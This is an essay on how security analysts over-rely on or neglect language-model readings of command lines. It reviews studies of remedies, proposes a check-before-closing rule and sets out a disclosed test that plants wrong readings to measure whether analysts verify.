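Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried briefly handing an automated task back to the human. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. A control group kept the automation throughout.

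All the groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had a ten-minute manual period detected significantly more afterwards. The manual period may have reminded people what the engine gauges looked like, or broken a habit of ignoring them.

The experiment ran for only 40 minutes after the manual period, so it doesn't show how often people would need another one. Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 would take up about 53 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Giving manual periods only to poor monitors is more attractive because it spares everyone else, but a SOC would first have to find out who is monitoring poorly. Working by hand would also give analysts practice at reading commands, which none of the reminders does. It would be less useful for a command the analyst has no idea how to read.

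### Thinking before accepting

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice. It might hide the advice until they have recorded their own answer, or make them wait to see it. Someone who has already written down "malicious" will notice if the model's answer is "benign", but someone who sees the model's answer first may never form their own opinion.

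Early results, from before language models were widely used, were encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people made one-off decisions, but the most effective versions also tended to be the most frustrating. The same paper cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

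*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on people reviewing a language model's output. The study gave 214 online participants five writing tasks. For each, GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft, and in three tasks the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step. Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready these were to use, answered any forcing questions assigned to their group, and then gave their feedback. One group identified what a step of the plan assumed. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third answered both sets of questions, and a control group answered neither.

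Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who considered a change accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The researchers' conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong, because these comparisons don't show that it worked better than asking no question.

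As published, a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, conflicts with the first. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The order of all four groups is also reversed, and the flawed plans appear easier to judge than the sound ones, although the raw scores showed the opposite. The statistical model may have been set up to predict inaccurate feedback, in which case the second analysis would also favour the assumptions question.

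The forcing questions at least had no obvious drawbacks. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts or how much effort they reported.

The main difficulty with answering first is that an analyst may have no answer. If she can't read a nested command, her reading would be a guess, and she'd have little reason to defend it against the model's fluent paragraph. Asking what the model's reading assumes seems more promising. "This is part of a software update" assumes that there is an update, and an analyst can look for one without knowing any PowerShell. But GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that Ghosh's participants chose from, and when a model misreads a command, its list may omit the assumption behind the error.

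### Why an explanation isn't a check

Asking a language model for its reasons may not help an analyst check its reading, because the model can produce a fluent rationale for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. If an analyst finds the explanation convincing for 90% of correct readings and also for 90% of wrong ones, being convinced gives her no information, and a reading that had a 2% chance of being wrong still does. If she instead compares the reading with a source that exposes four wrong readings in five, and finds no conflict, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 0.4%. The explanation may well leave her just as confident as the comparison does.

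*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance, but only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This result accounts for much of the conflict between earlier studies. A worked solution to a puzzle can be quick to check, but a reader given a paragraph on why a film review is positive still has to read the review to verify it.

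Some claims in a model's reading of a command are easier to verify than others. An analyst can quickly check "Line 14 creates an administrator account" by looking at line 14, but checking "The script does nothing else" takes as long as reading the whole script. A wrongly benign reading will often depend on a claim of the second kind, even if the model never states it. An option-by-option explanation may therefore make false alarms easier to catch but do little to help analysts catch missed attacks.

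### Putting the evidence within reach

The usual way to make answers easier to verify is to show the evidence beside them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers assess eight factual claims with a language model's help. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. They could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. The model was wrong on half the claims. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty that pointed out where the documents supported or contradicted the claim, and the rest got no explanation.

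| Explanation shown | Opened all the evidence | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 55% | 71% | 32% |

People opened significantly less of the evidence when they had an explanation to read. The differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. Explanations did not lead people to accept more wrong verdicts, but the group that opened the most evidence caught no more errors than the others. People who saw the uncertainty explanations accepted slightly fewer verdicts, both wrong and correct. If this effect is real, it looks more like they became suspicious of verdicts in general than better at judging them.

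Warren and colleagues say the evidence helped people evaluate the model, and many participants said so too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a later account of the study, adds that participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people caught because of it.

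The better-supported finding is that people open evidence when it is easy to reach. In Warren's study, about 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In an earlier question-answering study where the sources were links to outside pages, people clicked on one only 22–28% of the time. Convenience may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks differed and Warren's participants had up to five minutes per claim and nothing else to do. But it does fit what happened at the university SOC, where use of the companion rose after it began attaching screenshots.

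Highlighting marks the facts in the source that an answer relies on. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students verified a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster with highlights than without. Speed helps only if people still catch the errors, and the paper cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate. If a model overlooks the hidden half of a command, it will probably highlight the other half and draw the analyst's attention there.

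Checking is also wasted if people don't act on what they find. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants reviewed an AI's suggestions. Those who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. SOCs often have a similar imbalance, because escalating an alert requires written evidence, while closing one may take a single click. Making it easier to escalate a doubtful reading could catch errors that analysts already half suspect, but it would also bring in more false alarms.

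Participants' attitudes mattered more than their demographics. Those who were sceptical of AI beforehand caught more errors, and those who favoured automation accepted more wrong suggestions. This finding doesn't mean a SOC can make people sceptical by telling them to be.

### Evidence for and against

AI systems usually recommend an answer and defend it, but some designers would drop the verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes *evaluative AI*, in which the system presents evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the conclusion to the user. For a `whoami` command, an evaluative assistant might report that administrators' scripts often run it, and that intruders who have broken into a web server do too. The analyst's obvious next step would be to find out what launched it.

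Evaluative AI is appealing because it gives people no verdict to copy, but there is little direct evidence that it helps them catch errors. Two related results are discouraging. Warren's uncertainty explanations also presented agreement alongside conflict, and some participants found them contradictory and confused. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors who saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong answers more often than doctors who saw a single one. A ranked list still puts one answer first, so the experiment is a poor test of evaluative AI, but it shows that offering alternatives doesn't guarantee that people will weigh them.

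A balanced display could also encourage disuse. Nearly every administrative command has both an innocent and a hostile use, and an analyst who reads "it could be either" forty times a day will probably stop consulting the model.

### Marking the doubtful parts

If analysts can't check everything, marking the uncertain parts of a model's answer could show them where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares ways of marking uncertainty, from broad to fine. The finest version colours single words red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty. A word's uncertainty is one minus the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. Users can set a threshold below which words stay unmarked.

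Averaging can hide uncertainty about a single token. If a web address consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, its uncertainty score is about 0.26. With a threshold of 0.3, the address would not be flagged as uncertain, even though the model was unsure of the last token.

More fundamentally, a token's probability measures how predictable the word was, and a model can assign high probability to a false statement. If it confuses the Windows and Linux meanings of `ping -t`, it may assign high probability to every word of the wrong explanation. It might also split the probability between "shows" and "displays", and the software would then colour a word that nobody needs to check.

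People respond to displayed certainty. Warren's participants used the model's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 47% of the time when it was below. The percentage didn't indicate whether the model was right, because the researchers had chosen claims for which high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. Participants couldn't have known this. An uncertainty display can mislead people as easily as a confident sentence can if its numbers aren't related to the model's errors.

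Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose a display designed for security alerts. It corrects the detector's probabilities so that they match how often alerts turn out to be malicious, and then recommends escalation above a threshold based on costs:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so analysts should escalate an alert when its chance of being malicious is above about 9%. With the costs used earlier for command readings, the threshold would be 30 / 2,430, or 1.2%. Analysts should therefore close an alert with a 5% chance of being malicious under the first set of costs, but escalate it under the second. A display that shows only the percentage leaves them to work out which decision is right.

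Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the display only in simulation, however, using recorded network traffic and a fixed rule in place of the analyst. For the badly designed display, they assumed that the analyst would escalate only alerts with a probability of at least 70%, which largely explains the many missed attacks. They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, but a threshold of 9% would already send those alerts to a human. They have written a plan for testing the display on analysts. Using the display with a chat model would require a further step, because chat models don't normally give a calibrated probability that a command is malicious.

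### Weighing misuse against disuse

Most of this research was designed to reduce misuse, and evidence about disuse is thinner. The disuse column below is therefore partly inference.

| Remedy | Effect on misuse | Risk of disuse | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the aid fail | Large at first, for the type of failure seen | Moderate, since trust recovers slowly | Students |
| Reminders to verify | None detected | Low | Students |
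| Lessons on typical errors | Fewer wrong instructions followed | Unclear | Students |
| Accountability | Mixed | Moderate, if only mistakes in closing count | Pilots, students |
| Periodic manual work | More failures detected | Low, but the aid is off for a while | Simulator volunteers |
| Forcing questions | Mixed | Moderate, if people find them annoying | Mostly online volunteers |
| Evidence for and against | Little direct evidence | Moderate | Little tested |
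| Marking uncertainty | Depends on whether the marks track errors | High if many marks are false | Online volunteers |
| Evidence within reach | Probably helpful, size unknown | Low, and may reduce it | Online volunteers, students |

Making verification easier is the most promising remedy, because an analyst who can see the decoder's output next to the model's reading can quickly reject a wrong decoding and accept a right one with good reason. The other remedies mostly make people more suspicious or slow them down, and either effect can discourage them from using a good aid. However, easier verification only helps with errors that the displayed evidence can expose.

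Seeing the aid fail produced the strongest experimental result against following wrong advice. It would also complement such a display, because it gives people a reason to look at the evidence. Trust is slow to recover afterwards, which is a drawback where use is optional. The students in the simulator received the aid's diagnoses whether they wanted them or not, but an analyst who has lost trust in a chat model can stop using it.

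Few of the participants were clearly professionals doing something close to their own job. The exceptions included the pilots, on whom imposed accountability had no significant effect, and Spitzer's radiologists, who followed more wrong answers when they saw a ranked list. None of the experiments involved security staff or command readings. The students who benefited from seeing the aid fail had spent about four hours learning to diagnose the same faults by hand and had passed a test. Many analysts have had no comparable training in reading PowerShell, so even if a remedy makes them want to check, they may not know how.

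## Checking a command reading, and testing whether analysts do

An analyst checking a language model's reading of a command line needs a source that could contradict it. No single source covers decoding, function and meaning here, so the table gives sources for each. The example is again `powershell.exe -NoProfile -EncodedCommand dwBoAG8AYQBtAGkA`.

The times below are rough estimates for an analyst who knows the tools, since nobody seems to have measured them.

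| Layer | Source | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Decoder | Wrong or invented text | Anything the command fetches or builds as it runs | 30 seconds per encoding |
| Decoding | The machine's script record | Missed inner scripts, including downloaded ones | Values computed during the run, other scripting languages | 1–2 minutes |
| Function | Official documentation | Misdescribed or invented options | Errors about in-house or disguised programs | 1 minute per unfamiliar option |
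| Meaning here | Parent process | An innocent account of a command with a suspicious launcher | An intruder using a legitimate tool | 30 seconds |
| Meaning here | User, host history, network records | A false claim that the activity is routine | An intruder who imitates routine activity | 3–5 minutes |

### Recovering the text

To decode the example, cyberwarrior76's CyberChef recipe uses "From Base64" and then "Decode Text" with the encoding set to UTF-16LE. If the analyst copied the whole string and the model reported anything other than `whoami`, the model was wrong.

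A decoder is less useful when the decoded text fetches more code. *Building a Detection Foundation* (Perez, 2026), a guide from the security company TrustedSec, gives an example in which PowerShell downloaded a file from a shortened web address and ran a command stored inside it. By the time the company checked the address, the attacker had removed the file. Neither a decoder nor a language model could have worked out from the command line what the file contained.

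Windows can record the answer to this question in its event log. With script block logging turned on, PowerShell writes each block of code there, as event 4104, before running it. PowerShell decodes an encoded command before compiling it, so the entry for the example would read `whoami`. If a command downloads a script and runs it, the script gets its own entry.

Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015), which announced the feature, said the log would contain both the obfuscated and the readable version of a script. Perez explains that the log saves code exactly as it enters PowerShell, so an obfuscated script stays obfuscated there. A readable version appears only if the script decodes some text and hands it back to PowerShell to run. If a script assembles a web address piece by piece, the log won't show the finished address, because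 it never goes back to PowerShell as code. Microsoft's paper doesn't mention this gap. Language models also do badly with such addresses, so the log is weak in one of the places where a check is most needed.

An empty result from this log proves very little. The logging may have been off when the command ran, or the analyst may have searched the wrong log, since the older powershell.exe and the newer pwsh.exe write to separate ones. Perez adds that the default log size is often too small, so newer entries may have overwritten the one the analyst wants. PowerShell does log code containing certain suspicious keywords even with the feature off, but a bare `whoami` probably wouldn't trigger this.

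Keeping the record also creates a security risk. Scripts sometimes contain passwords, which then end up in the log, so Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows* recommends encrypting the entries.

### Looking up the options

Documentation is the right source for checking a claim about what an option does. Suppose a command includes `-ExecutionPolicy Bypass`, and the model describes this as permanently removing the machine's restrictions on running scripts. According to Microsoft's help page for PowerShell, the option applies only to the current session and does not change the policy stored in the registry. The mistake makes the command look worse than it is. A mistake can also understate what a command does. A model might describe `whoami /all` as displaying the user's name, but according to Microsoft's *whoami* page, it lists everything in the user's access token, including groups and privileges.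 That list is much more useful to an intruder than a name.

An analyst needs to look up only the options she doesn't know, and this should become quicker with practice. The bigger weakness is that a help page describes the genuine program, and an attacker can give a malicious file the same name, such as whoami.exe. The analyst should therefore also glance at the file's location and digital signature. If only her company uses the program, she may have to ask the person who maintains it.

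### Finding out whether it belongs

Perez describes how to trace a suspicious script. The analyst notes the time and user on the script record, then finds the matching process record to see what launched PowerShell. The analyst then uses the logon ID in that process record to find the logon and the address the user connected from.

In the `whoami` case, the immediate parent may be cmd.exe, which almost anything could have started. The analyst should keep going up the chain until she reaches a program that isn't a command shell. If that program is w3wp.exe, the web server process, she has enough to escalate and can stop.

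If it is the company's software installer, she can also check whether the installer normally uses this account and whether the same command has appeared on other machines on other nights. Tsegai and colleagues suggest that records of approved maintenance could settle some cases that logs leave ambiguous. PowerShell's logs don't list network connections, so she needs data from the firewall or another sensor to see them. A plain `whoami` doesn't need to contact an outside address, so a connection to one a few seconds later would be worth investigating.

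A search of the history can also fail if it is too narrow. Tsegai's team tested their triage system, AIDA, on 337 alerts from another simulated company, and it missed one attack. The model had searched for a web path that appeared only once in the intruder's sweep of the server, so it found only the original alert, and all three of its reviewing roles accepted the result. An analyst who searches for one exact encoded string could make the same mistake. Searching for any encoded PowerShell with the same parent process would be safer.

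None of these sources reliably exposes an intruder who has taken over the installer itself. The parent, account and timing would all look normal.

### Asking a model to check a model

Typing "are you sure?" takes much less effort, but in Tsegai's tests this kind of review within one conversation introduced far more wrong decisions than it corrected. This may be because models are bad at seeing their own mistakes. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui on 14 open-source models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors from another source. The average "blind spot" rate was 64.5%. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, so newer models may do better.

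Checking the reading in a new chat should help, but probably not enough. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model worked in a new conversation and was not told which model had produced an answer. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to accept, the researchers still found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

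*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Self-correction produced significant gains, especially on tasks with several steps of reasoning, although corrections that drew on outside sources were steadier. Reasoning again can sometimes fix a model's faulty deduction, but it can't reveal which program launched `whoami`.

A second model from a different developer seems a better check, but how much better depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, where two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and one closely related pair did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, but also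 between accurate models, which are the ones a security team would want to use.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

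By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tested how well models judge whether a piece of work meets its requirements, found less overlap. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The two results are compatible because the legal benchmark counted how often models chose the same wrong answer to questions they had got wrong, while the study of judges counted how often models misjudged the same requirements. Both measures matter for command readings, and nobody seems to have applied either to them. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since Anand and colleagues found 19 false alarms on security logs that were each raised by at least four of their five models.

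Suppose the first model misreads 2% of commands, and a second model repeats the mistake in 60% of those cases. If the second model also agrees with 98% of the correct readings, then a reading that both support is wrong about 1.2% of the time, a modest improvement on 2%. If the errors were independent, the figure would be about 0.04%, which is roughly what an analyst might expect.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists conditions that make a second model more independent. It should differ from the first model, work in a separate conversation, have no memory of earlier reviews and not be subordinate to the first. It can also be shown only the work itself, which here means that the analyst pastes in the command and leaves out the first model's reading. If the two readings differ, the analyst has good reason to open the decoder. A match is still weak evidence that the alert can be closed,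 especially as neither model was given the parent process.

Some of Tsegai's results support using disagreement in this way. The best of the five procedures escalated 134 of the 225 attack alerts. Escalating every alert that any of the five escalated would have caught 199, but would also have flagged 143 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%. The procedures differed in how they searched and reviewed, so even one model can give usefully different answers if it works from different evidence.

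Their tests of AIDA's parts support the same conclusion. A single copy of the model, following AIDA's procedure for gathering evidence, caught 50 of the 54 attacks in a set of 300 alerts. Adding a challenger and a judge did not change that number but cut false alarms from five to one. The sample is small, but the results suggest that better evidence gathering prevented most of the missed attacks, while the challenger and judge mainly removed false alarms.

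### Turning the explanation back into a command

Another method is back-translation, which Younghoo Lee of the security company Sophos used with GPT-3 before ChatGPT was released. Lee wanted the model to explain commands that abuse programs already installed on a machine. According to Gallagher, in *GPT for you and me* (2023), Lee showed it 24 sample commands with descriptions, then had it write several descriptions of a new command and turn each description back into a command. Software compared the results with the original and selected the description whose command came closest.

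Sophos' *GPT-3 and Cybersecurity* (2022) explains the scoring. The software represented each command as a vector and measured how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction. It then combined this score with others, including how well the description fitted a tag such as "account discovery". Sophos got its best results by combining the top two descriptions, but reported no accuracy figure for the task.

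Lee's method was for choosing the best of several descriptions, and it is weaker as a test of whether a description is true. It should catch omissions. If the model overlooks the half of a command that creates an administrator account, that half will be missing from the reconstruction. But the method will miss a mistake that the model makes both when describing the command and when reconstructing it. If a model misreads `-t` in the Windows version of `ping` as a limit on network hops, it will describe it that way and then turn "limits network hops" back into `-t`, so the reconstruction will match the original even though the description is wrong.

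The score can mislead in other ways. A description that just repeats the encoded string can reproduce the command exactly without explaining anything. A good description of an encoded `whoami` command might produce only `whoami`, which looks little like the original encoded line. Back-translation is easy to automate and could flag missing pieces, but the analyst would still need a decoder and a help page.

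### Before closing, and before escalating

The earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile supports checking before closing an alert, and Bono's trial suggests that analysts are also most likely to defer to the AI at that point. A workable rule would be for analysts to check every reading before closing an alert as benign, check lightly before escalating, and use the model for decoding and drafting but not for the verdict.

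AIDA behaves similarly. It averaged 4.8 calls to its search tools before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the procedures it replaced made about as many calls before closing as before escalating.

Before closing an alert, the analyst should always run the decoder and look up what launched the command, which takes about a minute. If both fit an innocent explanation she can name, and she knows the command's options, she can close the alert. Otherwise she should go on to check the documentation, the account, the host's history and the network records, which brings the total to around five minutes. An explanation such as "This is the nightly installation script, which runs under this account" counts if she has seen a record of it, but "It looks routine" doesn't.

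Before escalating, an analyst need only run the decoder and attach its output and the parent process to the ticket. The next reviewer then has something to read besides the model's paragraph.

The model is still useful for working out how many encodings a command has and in what order to undo them, with a decoder to confirm the result. It can also draft the ticket. But asking it about a command as simple as `whoami` may be pointless. Banstola and colleagues observe that an assistant defeats its purpose if verifying its work takes more effort than doing the work by hand. Here the analyst would check the reading with a decoder, a help page and a process record, the same things she would have used without a model. The model saves effort on longer commands, where its reading gives her a list of claims to verify.

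The table estimates how much time the rule would take. Singh and colleagues recorded just over 30 queries a day across eSentire's whole SOC in early 2024. If 31% of those concerned commands, the same share as over the full ten months, analysts requested about nine command readings a day. The table treats all nine as leading to closures, so it slightly overstates the time needed. Its last column assumes, as before, that a missed attack adds 40 hours of work.

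| Checking nine readings a day | Minutes a day | Hours a year | Missed attacks it must prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute check on all nine | 9 | 55 | 1.4 |
| One minute on six, five minutes on three | 21 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Five-minute check on all nine | 45 | 274 | 6.8 |

Even the most time-consuming version would take each of the 25 analysts who used the model in February 2024 less than two minutes a day. A company that monitors many customers may well see enough attacks to justify the middle row. A small SOC whose analysts ask about two or three malicious commands a year would struggle to justify it unless a missed attack does far more damage than 40 hours of analyst time is worth. The one-minute check is easier to justify, and it would take almost no time if the console displayed the decoded text and the parent process automatically.

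Automation becomes necessary if the assistant explains every command without being asked. With 200 readings a day, five-minute checks would take nearly 17 hours.

### Planting wrong readings

A SOC that adopts the rule will want to know whether analysts follow it, and whether following it catches errors. The most direct test is to plant some wrong readings. Bono did this with emails, and with some changes it could work for commands.

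Real malicious commands are too rare and too risky for this test, so the SOC would stage alerts by replaying commands from old incidents or from its own attack exercises. It would also create the surrounding records, because otherwise the analyst would have no parent process to find.

Bono's false explanations were artificial, but for commands, a model's real mistakes would be better where the SOC can get them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that tests of how well one model catches another's errors should use errors the other model really made, because a checker can be excellent at spotting artificial errors and still miss real ones. The same is probably true of people. The SOC could run its chat model on a few hundred known malicious commands and keep the readings that make them seem harmless. The test should include errors in decoding, function and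 meaning, because analysts may be good at catching one kind and bad at another.

Before the programme starts, managers should tell analysts that some readings will be deliberately wrong and roughly how often, but not which ones. They should also say that nobody will use the results in performance reviews. A secret test would better measure how analysts normally behave, but analysts who found out might stop trusting both the model and their managers. That trust matters because a SOC depends on people reporting their own mistakes.

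The console must also correct each planted reading before any ticket closes. When the analyst submits her decision, the console records it, holds the ticket, and shows her the correct reading and the evidence that would have exposed the error. It should do the same before an escalation reaches a colleague or a customer. If she leaves the alert open, the console should show the correction by the end of her shift, in case she has copied the false reading into her notes.

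The test also needs a comparison group without readings. It is fairest to assign a staged command to a group when the analyst asks about it, because both groups then contain only commands that somebody wanted help with. Half the time she gets the wrong reading, and half the time she gets a notice that no reading is available and uses her usual tools.

### How many cases, and for how long

Suppose the SOC wants to be able to detect a rise in missed attacks as large as the one in Bono's trial, from 17% to 46%. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

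*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.17, *p*₂ is 0.46 and *p̄* is their average, 0.315. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The answer is just over 39, or about 40 cases per group. On average, analysts would miss about 7 of the 40 commands without a reading and 18 of the 40 with a wrong one.

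If the SOC gets nine readings a day and one in 20 is a test case, it collects 0.45 test cases a day and needs 178 days, or about six months, to reach 80.

That assumes the cases are independent, but several cases from one analyst provide less information than the same number from different analysts. If the two groups consist of different analysts, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per analyst and *ρ* measures how alike one analyst's results are. With eight cases per analyst and a *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the SOC would need 68 cases per group and about ten months. At eSentire, eleven of the 45 analysts sent about 82% of the queries, so most cases would come from a few analysts. Assigning each case to a group separately, so that every analyst contributes to both groups, avoids most of this increase.

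A single SOC of this size could not practically detect smaller effects. Detecting a rise from 17% to 27% would take about 270 cases per group and more than three years of testing. Several SOCs could pool their results instead.

The programme will probably make analysts look more careful than they usually are, because they know that errors are coming, meet more of them than usual, and learn from catching one to look for the next. Each analyst's response to their first planted error is therefore the best guide to their ordinary habits, and the SOC should report those responses separately. It should also track how often analysts use the model. If queries fall sharply once the programme begins, the test is causing disuse.

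### Complacency or lack of skill?

Suppose analysts catch 30% of the planted errors. It would be tempting to call them complacent, but the catch rate is the product of two numbers:

share of errors caught = share of readings checked × share of errors that a check catches

One team might check 35% of the model's readings and catch 85% of the errors in those, while another might check 85% and catch 35%. Both teams catch about 30% of all errors. The first team knows how to check but usually doesn't, so a reminder or a better display might help. The second team already checks most readings and would catch only 35% of the errors even if it checked them all, so its analysts need training or clearer evidence.

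To tell the teams apart, the SOC needs a log of which sources each analyst opened before deciding. A source is only useful if it could reveal the error, so if the problem is the parent process, running a decoder on the command should count as a check that couldn't have worked. If an analyst catches an error without opening anything, it should count as checked, since the analyst must have spotted it in the command itself.

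The SOC also needs a skills test. It would give the same analysts similar commands with wrong readings and tell them to verify everything, with no queue to clear. Anyone who misses an error on this test probably lacks the skill to catch it on a busy shift.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Closes alerts without opening the relevant source, but catches such errors in the skills test | Misuse, in the form of complacency |
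| Opens the relevant source, closes anyway, but catches such errors in the skills test | Misuse, in the form of automation bias, or haste |
| Opens the relevant source, closes anyway, and fails the skills test | Lack of skill |
| Checks before closing, and skips checks before escalating or when a check wouldn't pay | Sound reliance |
| Rejects correct readings or stops asking, and works more slowly with no gain in accuracy | Disuse |

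The last two rows depend on the ordinary readings, which make up 19 of every 20. A senior analyst would have to check a sample of them to establish which were correct. Without that sample, a team that rejected every reading would appear to perform best.

A closure target may still be the cause of a result in the first row. Recording the queue length beside each case would take almost no effort and would show whether analysts check fewer readings on busy days.
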